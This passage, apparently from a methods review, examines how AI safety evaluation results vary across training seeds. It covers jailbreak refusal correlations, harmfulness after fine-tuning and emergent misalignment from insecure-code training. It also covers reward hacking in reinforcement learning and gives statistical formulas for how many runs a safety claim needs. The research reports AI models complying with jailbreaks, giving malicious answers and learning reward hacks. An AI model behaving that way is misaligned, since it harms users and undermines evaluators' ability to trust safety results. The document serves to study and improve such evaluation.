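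They conjecture a trade-off between performance and reproducibility, because riddling appeared at the learning rate that gave the best results. In Jordan's experiments, however, the learning rate with the highest average accuracy also had the smallest spread in test scores, and doubling it increased the true variance about fivefold. Both results can hold if the best learning rate makes the final weights unpredictable but the accuracy consistent.

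Ly and Gong acknowledge that riddling does not predict how much accuracy varies between runs. It also does not prevent evaluators from estimating how often each outcome occurs. If 60.7% of runs reach a particular outcome, evaluators could estimate that share from 100 independent runs with a standard error of about 5 points, whatever the value of φ.

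## How much do safety results vary from one training run to another?

Two language models that share a recipe can refuse harmful requests about equally often and still fail on different ones. Chang and colleagues measured variation in both the refusal rate and the specific failures across 150 models with one billion parameters. They used 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining seeds for each dataset, and two post-training seeds for each base model. All the models had the same architecture and safety training, so the 25 recipes differ only in their pretraining data.

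### Which prompts a model fails on

For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the non-refusal rates on the 3,212 jailbreak prompts described earlier:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, but different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same recipe, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the recipe | 0.779 |

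The order was the same in all 25 recipes. A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the pretraining data lowered it by only another 0.032.

These figures include a correction for sampling noise. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. The researchers first estimated each model's reliability ρ, the correlation they would expect between two independent sets of 20 answers from that model. They split its answers into two sets of ten, found the correlation h between the two sets, and converted it to the value for 20 answers with the formula ρ = 2h/(1 + h). They then divided the observed correlation r between models a and b by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

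corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ · ρ_b)

Twelve models with the same recipe had reliabilities of about 0.945. The observed correlation was 0.930 for pairs from the same pretraining run and 0.767 for pairs from different runs. Correcting for unreliability raises these correlations to 0.984 and 0.81. The correction removes only the noise from sampling answers, so errors by the judge remain.

A correlation of 0.811 leaves room for large practical differences. If one model failed to refuse a prompt at least nine times in ten, a model with a different post-training seed did the same 75.0% of the time, and a model with a different pretraining seed did so 60.9% of the time. Some prompts used one of 91 jailbreak templates, and the most successful template against one model was also the most successful against another in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different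 runs of the same recipe. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, compared with 2.2% on a model with a different post-training seed.

Models also agree partly because nearly all of them refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest templates. When the researchers subtracted each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, the difference in correlation between the two kinds of pair rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The remaining pattern is so distinctive that a model's results on 50 random prompts identified its pretraining run from all 75 about 98% of the time.

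The distinctive pattern differs between pretraining runs even when they share a seed. After post-training, models from the original run and the two same-seed reruns described earlier had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Rounding and other differences in hardware and software therefore lowered the correlation by about 82% as much as a new seed did. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

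Even the small advantage of the same-seed reruns may not be general. On harmless prompts, they agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). To learn how a particular model behaves, an evaluator has to test that model's weights, because training again with the same seed produces a model with different weaknesses.

Post-training is much more repeatable. Twelve models were post-trained twice with the same seeds, and the corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999. Rounding errors changed the weights but had no measurable effect on which jailbreaks worked.

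### How often a model fails

Correlation is unaffected by a shift that is the same on every prompt. If one model fails 10 points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation is still 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average non-refusal rate separately. Across the 150 models, the recipe accounted for 49% of its variance (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. Still, pretraining data seems to have a much larger influence on how often jailbreaks work than on which ones do.

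One model isn't enough to estimate its recipe's average reliably. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of comparisons, measured against the average of all six models per recipe. This happened because single models typically differed from their recipe's average by 3.44 points on the judge's scale, while the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. If both the averages and the differences from them were normally distributed with these spreads, the order would be wrong about 25% of the time.

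Changing the order of the post-training examples can change a model's refusal rate by several points. Chang and colleagues repeated the preference tuning of OLMo 2 1B with three different orders, and the resulting models refused 37.3%, 30.9% and 29.7% of a set of harmless prompts designed to test over-refusal. Repeating the first run with the same seed gave 36.7%. The models trained in different orders still agreed closely on which prompts to refuse, with correlations of 0.981 to 0.989. A developer who trained only one of them could report an over-refusal rate more than 7 points from what another order would have given.

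### What judge errors and model size leave open

The judge greatly overstated how often jailbreaks worked, as described earlier. Nearly all its errors were refusals that it mistook for compliance.

A judge error that raises every model's rate in the same proportion doesn't change the correlations. But two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each. Pairs from the same pretraining run had a higher correlation than pairs from different runs, by 0.156 with the researchers' labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same answers. Neither figure is corrected for sampling noise.

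The human result has a wide interval, from 0.036 to 0.294. The two annotators also disagreed systematically about what counts as a refusal, though each one's labels alone gave a positive difference. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size under accurate labels is uncertain.

The variance shares are more sensitive to judge errors. The researchers corrected the average rates with one factor for each source of prompts, which assumes that the judge is equally accurate for all recipes. Their audit included only about 16 answers per recipe, too few to test that assumption. If the style of some recipes' models leads the judge to misread their answers more often, part of the 49% of variance attributed to the recipe is judge error.

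Model size is the other main weakness. The effect of a new pretraining run was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for those with 300 million and 0.171 for those with a billion. With no steady trend across these three sizes, there is little basis for predicting the effect in models hundreds of times larger. All the base models also came from one family, and their post-training stopped before reinforcement learning, a stage that many developers now use heavily. Changing the safety data, however, left the effect almost the same (0.178 against 0.175).

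### Fine-tuning seeds and repeated answers

Many developers fine-tune a finished model for a particular purpose, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score.

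Among many comparisons, the score varied most across seeds for Llama after four passes through one dataset, where it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that range is sampling noise, because the models gave only one sampled answer per request. For five equally harmful models, sampling noise alone would produce a range of at most about 0.05 on average, so the seeds probably did make a difference. The typical difference between seeds is smaller than in this widest case.

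The main finding, that fine-tuning on these datasets made the models considerably more harmful, held for every seed. Smaller effects were less reliable. On average, the Llama models were more harmful when they sampled answers with more randomness, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied variation without retraining. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (levels of sampling randomness). A sampling seed fixes the random choices made while a model writes a response and does not affect training. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across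 their 20 responses.

That measure counts a label as unstable after even a single exception. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a request each time and otherwise refuses, it has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 answers. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous categories. For one model, 89% of requests for copyrighted material had unstable labels, but no requests about self-harm did. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, labels changed for 5% to 12% of requests, which Larsen attributes to hardware effects and inconsistent judging.

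Instability on individual prompts has little effect on a model's overall rate, because most of the changes cancel out. If a model refuses 79% of 876 requests, sampling one answer to each gives the overall rate a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points. Fraser and colleagues compare overall rates across different trained models, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

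### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To test how reliably this happens, Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

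Seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. For the other five, the table shows how many points insecure code lowered the score relative to secure code. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
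| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently. But counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement between seeds. In the three inconsistent models, the score fell with both seeds, and Llama's non-significant drop of 0.99 is almost as large as Qwen3-30B-Base's significant drop of 1.00.

The seeds may differ mainly in when misalignment appears. The researchers tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that misalignment usually emerged late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In the three inconsistent models, the run that became misaligned still looked safe at step 28, 32 or 36 of 40. If misalignment had started slightly later, the run would have ended before showing it. Even in Qwen3-235B, where both runs became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed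 and step 12 with the other. If this explanation is right, longer training would make the seeds agree more, but the experiment did not test that.

Other studies found less variation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields, with three seeds for each dataset. All the datasets caused a similar degree of misalignment, which would have been hard to see if results had differed greatly between seeds.

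Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training runs that learned bad financial advice equally well but stayed better aligned in general. They varied the learning-rate schedule instead of the seed and found no clear examples. The largest differences between runs also shrank as the test sample grew, which means that much of the apparent variation was sampling error. This experiment used one model and one dataset, and changing the seed might have effects that changing the schedule does not.

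Similar overall scores can again hide differences in behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates often had very different profiles, and they warn that the usual rates depend heavily on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the original study of emergent misalignment, where the rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. That gap is larger than most of the differences between seeds in this section.

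Few studies compare seeds for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces a reward-hacking experiment in a simulated environment, relies mostly on single-seed runs and calls the lack of averages over several seeds an important gap. Some of its agents never hacked, possibly because they were too poorly trained to find the hack. There is also little evidence on deception. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of seeds includes deception but combines it with seven other categories in a single score.

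### Why reinforcement learning may split runs

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training examples. It samples several answers to a task, a grader gives each one a reward, and the update makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Training can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples, so the answers it happens to sample early may affect what it learns later.

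Suppose a model can respond to a task in three ways. Methods A and B both succeed and earn a reward of 1, while method C fails and earns 0. In a simple mathematical model, each method i has an adjustable score ηᵢ, and its probability wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ). The average update is then

change in ηᵢ ∝ wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the method's reward and r̄ is the current average reward. A and B have the same advantage over the average, but whichever is more probable gets the larger update because the model tries it more often. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that if A starts out more probable than B, the ratio of their probabilities keeps rising throughout training.

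For example, let the model succeed 10% of the time at first and use A for 60% of its successes. Solving the equations for very small steps gives:

| Success rate | Share of successes that use A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

The reward never favours A over B. If the two start equal, the average update keeps them equal, but training uses a limited sample of answers, so chance makes them unequal. With a success rate of 10% and eight answers per task, about four groups in five contain at most one success. An early update therefore often favours whichever method produced the single success.

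The research group Geodesic simulated this in a 2026 post. Runs that started with identical probabilities for A and B ended with very different ones. Outcomes varied more when the learning rate was high and the groups of answers were small, because each update then depended more on chance.

In the example, a tiny imbalance between A and B grows only about tenfold as the success rate rises from 10% to 99%. (In a Pólya urn, an early imbalance persists but doesn't grow on average.) Runs therefore split widely only if chance first creates a sizeable imbalance. A rate of separation would measure the tenfold growth but not the chance events that created the imbalance, so it couldn't by itself predict how widely runs differ.

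Such splits would matter for safety if one of the methods were harmful. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest method solves 80% of tasks and a hack always earns the full reward. If the model starts out strongly favouring the honest method, the average update leads it to learn that method first. With sampled answers, however, the model tries the hack early in some runs from the same start and learns it instead. With enough training, the average update leads to the hack from any starting point, because the hack earns more. In this case, a difference between runs may reflect only how soon the model finds the hack.

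Good and bad motives may also earn the same reward. Geodesic simulated a model that could complete its training tasks for either an aligned or a misaligned reason, with the same reward for both. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two reasons had identical success rates during training but behaved differently in new situations. This is a version of the underspecification described earlier.

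All of this is theory. Geodesic cautions that its simulations don't prove that language models behave this way, and the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues assumes that a model's methods stay fixed during training and only how often it uses each one changes.

Their experiments on language models test a different part of the theory. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. One character answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while the other did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Across five seeds, the model came to use the first character almost always, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The two characters earned different rewards, so the theory predicts that every run will favour the same one. The experiment shows that reinforcement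 learning can consistently select one pattern of behaviour, but it does not test whether chance decides between equally rewarded patterns.

### Splits that researchers have measured

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, observed a split between seeds in a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. They varied how often the suggestion was right, using three seeds for each setting, and then tested whether the model followed wrong suggestions.

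| How often the training suggestions were right | Seeds that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

This pattern fits the theory. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so following suggestions improves accuracy only when they are right more often than that. Learning the arithmetic improves accuracy more, and a model trained without suggestions reached 99%. A run that starts following suggestions before it learns arithmetic may keep following them, while a run that learns arithmetic first would gain little accuracy by following them.

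Soubki and colleagues measured the split, but they did not test whether early successes determined which runs split. The seeds also received different training problems, so luck in sampling answers was not the only difference between them. With three seeds per setting, the true share of runs that would adopt the habit is very uncertain.

They did show how the habit spread within a run, with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows a trait, such as following a wrong suggestion, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which one update changes that answer's probability. Then

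change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance over the model's answers before the update. If 20% of answers show the trait and an update makes each of them 10% more probable, the trait's frequency rises to 22%. Adding up these changes over training reproduced the measured change to within 0.016, on average across seeds. But the calculation needs the model's probabilities both before and after each update, so it explains a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues say that it can't forecast a run, and it therefore can't identify in advance which seeds will split.

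Splits also occur in much simpler systems. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained an agent with 50 seeds on a simulated gene-therapy task that required a sequence of actions. When the agent had no information about which stage it had reached, the results fell into two groups. With 16 of the seeds, it completed the key sequence at most 15% of the time. With the other seeds it did better, but the results varied widely, so the average over all 50 would describe neither group well.

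Some reinforcement learning varies less between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning tasks, starting three runs from the same checkpoint with different task orders and sampled answers. Success rates on familiar tasks, which measure ability rather than safety, were 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%.

Agreement among three seeds can also be luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in simulated physical tasks, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. In two of its eight environments, the estimated uncertainty was larger with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. If a harmful behaviour appears in one run in five, there is about a 50% chance that none of three runs will show it.

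## How many seeds do different safety claims need?

A safety score can support several kinds of claim, which need different evidence. Evaluators can show that one released checkpoint refuses 95% of jailbreaks by testing that checkpoint more thoroughly, but they need more training runs to show that models trained the same way refuse 95% on average.

| Claim | What evaluators need more of |
|---|---|
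| This checkpoint fails on x% of prompts | Prompts and sampled answers |
| Models from this recipe fail on x% of prompts on average | Training runs |
| The next model from this recipe will fail on at most x% | Training runs, which help only up to a point |
| Recipe A is safer than recipe B | Training runs of both |
| Fewer than 5% of runs develop a certain serious failure | Training runs, usually dozens |

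### Testing one checkpoint

Suppose testers give a checkpoint Q prompts and sample k answers to each. If pᵢ is the chance that the model fails to refuse prompt i, the average rate over those prompts has a standard error of

√( average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (Q·k) )

With 3,212 prompts and 20 answers to each, Chang and colleagues estimate this error at 0.15 percentage points. The error is larger if the claim extends to other prompts of the same kind. In twelve of their models, the non-refusal rate had a variance of about 0.12 between prompts, so 3,212 new, independent prompts would give a standard error of √(0.12/3,212), or 0.6 points. Sampling more answers to the same prompts hardly reduces this larger error, so testers with a large budget should write new prompts.

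Prompts that share a template are not independent, which makes the true error even larger. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for the same problem in tests of AI agents that operate a computer. The method draws test scenarios at random with replacement, then draws attempts within each chosen scenario, and recalculates the score. Repeating this many times shows how much the score would vary. Resampling only the attempts would greatly understate the uncertainty.

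Small tests are especially noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 sampling seeds for each of nine finished models. The largest were on a mathematics test of only 30 questions. The paper recommends averaging at least ten test runs. On a 30-question test, ten runs would reduce the standard error from 9 points to 3 for a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

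Ten test runs of one checkpoint provide no information about a second training run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that 200 evaluation questions do not provide "200 independent training seeds". Several checkpoints from one run do not count as several runs either, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the same run.

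*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, argues that one training run is enough if the variation within it limits the possible error. It accepts a single run as evidence of a measured speed-up but not of a 2-point gain in accuracy. Safety scores, like accuracy, need more than one run, because separate runs of the same recipe differ by far more than the error visible within a run.

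### Estimating a recipe's average

The standard deviation between independent runs, σ, was 3.44 points on the judge's scale for the models of Chang and colleagues. It combines standard deviations of 2.7 points from pretraining, 2.1 from post-training and 0.15 from sampling answers, whose squares add up to σ².

The average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a margin of ±m, the number of runs is therefore

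n = (1.96·σ / m)²

With σ = 3.44, a margin of ±2 points requires 12 runs (n = 11.4, rounded up), and a margin of ±1 point requires 46. σ is the only property of the training recipe in this formula, so a divergence rate could help set the number of runs only by predicting σ.

The factor 1.96 applies only when σ is known. Evaluators who estimate σ from the same few runs need a larger factor from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the chance that those runs are unusually similar. The factor is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.16 for fourteen. With this correction, a margin of ±2 points takes about 14 runs instead of 12, and three runs give a margin of about ±8.5 points instead of ±3.9.

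*ufakzeka-1* (2026), the report on a small Turkish language model, shows how little three runs can establish. Models trained with the same recipe but three different seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 times on a test of whether the model describes its own identity correctly. The average is 45 failures, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 81.

The estimate of σ is itself unreliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and changed only the seed across three runs. The standard deviation of accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Because n grows with the square of σ, the top of that interval requires about 145 times as many runs as the bottom.

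*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends a pilot study of at least 20 runs to estimate σ. In one of its examples, the correct σ calls for 17 runs per group, but a pilot of five runs could underestimate σ enough to suggest only seven. The paper also recommends training more runs than the formula gives. Few developers can afford 20 pretraining runs as a pilot, so most would have to estimate σ from smaller models or similar training recipes.

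Borrowing σ is risky because it depends on what the test measures. On harmless prompts, the models of Chang and colleagues had a σ of 4.51 points, so estimating over-refusal to within ±2 points would take 20 runs instead of 12. The contrast is sharper in the Greek study, where all three runs reasoned in Greek when asked a question in Greek, but ignored the requested format in 3%, 10% and 41% of answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one language model on 13 tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of its score ranged from 0.07 to 18.2 points across tasks. By the formula, a margin of ±2 points would take one run at the low end and 319 at the high end.

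### Predicting the next run

A developer who retrains a model on the same recipe wants to know how that particular model will behave. Its score differs from the recipe's average by an amount with standard deviation σ, and the average of the earlier runs has an error of its own. The 95% range for the next score is

average ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

where s is the estimate of σ from n earlier runs and t is the factor from Student's distribution. With s = 3.44, the margin is ±17 points after three runs and ±7.9 after twelve. It never falls below ±6.7, even after thousands of runs, because the next run brings its own random deviation.

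The next model has at least a 95% chance of staying under a limit only if the recipe's true average is at least 5.7 points below that limit. Once the model exists, testing it directly takes about 2 GPU-hours, so a forecast from earlier runs is a poor substitute.

### Comparing two recipes

The number of seeds became a concern in reinforcement learning after *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings. It split the runs into two groups of five, and a standard test found a significant difference between the groups. Colas and colleagues also compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm and obtained p = 0.031.

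Guarding against such false alarms makes real differences harder to detect. The usual compromise allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size Δ. The calculation has three steps:

1. With n runs of each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ·√(2/n).
2. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it.
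3. So Δ = 2.80·σ·√(2/n), which gives n = 2·(2.80·σ/Δ)².

If the recipes have different spreads, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ². The table uses σ = 3.44. The last column accounts for estimating σ from the same runs.

| True difference between recipes (points) | Runs per recipe, σ known | Runs per recipe, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 47 | 48 |
| 1 | 186 | 187 |

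A difference of 3.5 points is as large as the standard deviation among the 25 recipes' averages, so many realistic comparisons would take more than 17 runs of each recipe. Testing several kinds of harm raises the number further. If there are no real differences, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring p < 0.005 on each test keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of runs needed from 16 to 26.

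*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses the same calculation to compute a "seed budget" for speech models. Detecting a given difference in how evenly a model serves people with different accents would take 94 runs per configuration, which the paper calls "more than anyone will train". On another measure, the number of runs needed fell from five to one when training speech increased from 460 to 960 hours. Because σ was estimated from only six runs, the paper presents these numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

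Even a well-established difference between averages is a weak guide to which of two individual models is safer. If the scores are roughly normal, the chance that one run of the safer recipe beats one run of the other is Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. For a 3.5-point difference, it is 76%. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend judging methods by this probability instead of by their averages alone. This probability is relevant to safety because a developer usually releases a model from a single run.

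Evaluators can pair runs by applying two post-training methods to the same pretrained models. If a pretraining run shifts the score equally under both methods, its effect cancels in the difference, leaving only the post-training deviation of 2.1 points. Detecting a 3.5-point difference then takes about eight pretrained models, each post-trained both ways, instead of 17 for each method.

The full saving is unlikely, however. Chang and colleagues post-trained the same pretrained models on two sets of safety data. Across prompts, the corrected correlation was 0.558 between models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety data, and 0.470 between models that differed in both. A pretraining run's particular weaknesses therefore carried over only partly from one set of safety data to the other. Average rates might carry over better, since this comparison concerns individual prompts.

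Researchers now commonly use three training runs at most. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that pretraining comparisons at its scale seldom use several independent seeds, and cites two studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method once. It uses three seeds for most of its own comparisons. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* also mostly uses three for its 7-billion-parameter models. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

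Three runs per method are too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level with the exact Mann–Whitney test, a common test that compares only the order of the scores. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the test can't return a p-value below 0.10 with three runs in each group. Six scores can split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in 2 of these every score in one group is higher than every score in the other, so the smallest p-value is 2/20. With four runs per group, it is 2/70, or 0.03.

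When Colas and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare groups of five runs of the same algorithm, it gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5%. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, do recommend a bootstrap for three to ten runs. But they resample runs separately within each of many tasks, such as 26 Atari games, and then combine the results, so they have far more scores. Even then, their intervals were too narrow with three runs. Colas and colleagues' warning applies to an evaluator with one safety score per run.

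### Failures that appear in few runs

An average can hide a serious problem that develops in only a few runs, such as reward hacking. The relevant quantity is then the share p of runs that develop the failure, which evaluators should define before they see the results. If runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Excluding a rate of p with 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%:

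(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For small rates, the answer is close to 3/p. The formula also works in reverse. Three clean runs exclude only failure rates above 63%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an upper limit of 36.9% after no successes in eight runs. (It uses a two-sided interval. The one-sided limit used here would be 31%.)

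This calculation doesn't depend on σ or on the shape of the distribution of scores, but it assumes that every run was clean and that the test would have caught the failure. If one run fails, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 93 runs in total instead of 59. If no failures are detected but the test catches only half of the runs that have the failure, the number is 119, because a 5% failure rate would produce detections in only 2.5% of runs. Testing each model more thoroughly is much cheaper than training 60 more.

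### When runs fall into two groups

In the Greek fine-tuning study, the three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and their average, 73.8, is not close to any of them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may collapse, instead of every run varying a little around the average. The data are consistent with that, but one low score out of three is also consistent with a true share of collapsing runs anywhere from 1% to 91%.

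Suppose that four in five training runs produce a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the fifth produces one that complies with 42%. The average is 10% and σ is 16 points, though no model has a rate near 10%. An evaluator who tests three runs has a 51% chance of getting only models from the 2% group. The evaluator would then estimate a tiny σ and report a narrow interval around 2%. Using the t-distribution would not correct this, because the sample contains no sign of the second group.

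*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied such distributions in abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. When scores form two groups, a single run or the average of a few tends to be near the more common outcome. The share of successful runs can rise gradually with model size, while the most common score jumps when the successful group becomes the larger one. The same could happen with safety. If a change to the training recipe raised the share of unsafe runs from 10% to 30%, a developer who trained one model before and one after would most likely see no difference.

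The paper's remedy is to estimate separately how often a run succeeds and how well the successful runs perform. For safety, the corresponding quantities are the share of runs that fail and the severity of their failures. The formula for rare failures applies to the share of runs that fail.

Standard advice for handling unusual runs can hide safety failures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores so that a few extreme results can't distort it. In the example above, it would exclude every unsafe model and come out at 2%. They also suggest showing the whole distribution of scores, which suits safety better because the failing runs stay visible.

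### Runs that share a pretrained model

Pretraining is so expensive that evaluators will often post-train one pretrained model several times. These runs share its deviation from the recipe's average, so they are not independent. With B pretraining runs and P post-training runs of each, the squared standard error of the recipe's average is

σ_B²/B + σ_P²/(B·P)

where σ_B is the standard deviation from pretraining and σ_P is the one from post-training, including the small sampling error. Chang and colleagues calculated the standard error, in points, for nine designs:

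| Pretraining runs | 1 post-training seed each | 2 each | 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each gave a smaller standard error than one pretraining run with four post-training seeds. By the same formula, reaching a standard error of 1 point takes 12 pretraining runs with one post-training seed each. With fewer than eight pretraining runs, no number of post-training seeds can bring the standard error that low.

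Another way to describe this is to ask how many fully independent runs would give the same precision:

effective number of runs = B·P / (1 + (P − 1)·ρ), with ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_P²)

ρ is the share of the between-run variance that comes from pretraining, about 0.62. Four post-training runs of one pretrained model give as much information as 1.4 independent runs. A thousand would give only as much as 1.6, because the effective number of independent runs can't exceed 1/ρ for each pretrained model. An evaluator who treated a thousand such runs as independent would report a margin of error about 25 times too narrow.

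Anything else that all the runs have in common has the same effect. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation in small models, using 200 seeds for each. Drawing a different sample of training data changed the results most, and the initial weights usually contributed less than half as much variance. They therefore advise varying as many sources as possible, so that the runs do not all share one lucky or unlucky choice. Randomising more sources while tuning the settings only once came closer to the ideal of repeating everything, including the tuning, and used 1/51 of the compute. But if a safety claim is about a recipe with a fixed dataset, resampling the data would add variation that the claim does not cover.

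**The cheapest mix of runs.** Let C_B be the cost of one pretraining run and C_P the cost of post-training and testing one model. The total cost is B·(C_B + P·C_P). Multiplying it by the squared standard error cancels B and leaves

(σ_B² + σ_P²/P)·(C_B + P·C_P)

This product is the cost of reaching a given precision. Setting its derivative with respect to P to zero gives the best number of post-training seeds for each pretraining run:

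P = (σ_P/σ_B)·√(C_B/C_P)

For the one-billion-parameter models of Chang and colleagues, C_B was about 745 GPU-hours and C_P about 32 (30 for post-training and 2 for testing). So P = (2.1/2.7)·√(745/32) = 3.8, or about four. The two variances are uncertain, but the values that the data allow put P between 2.5 and 5. P also doesn't need to be exact, since three post-training seeds take less than 1% more GPU-hours than four for the same precision.

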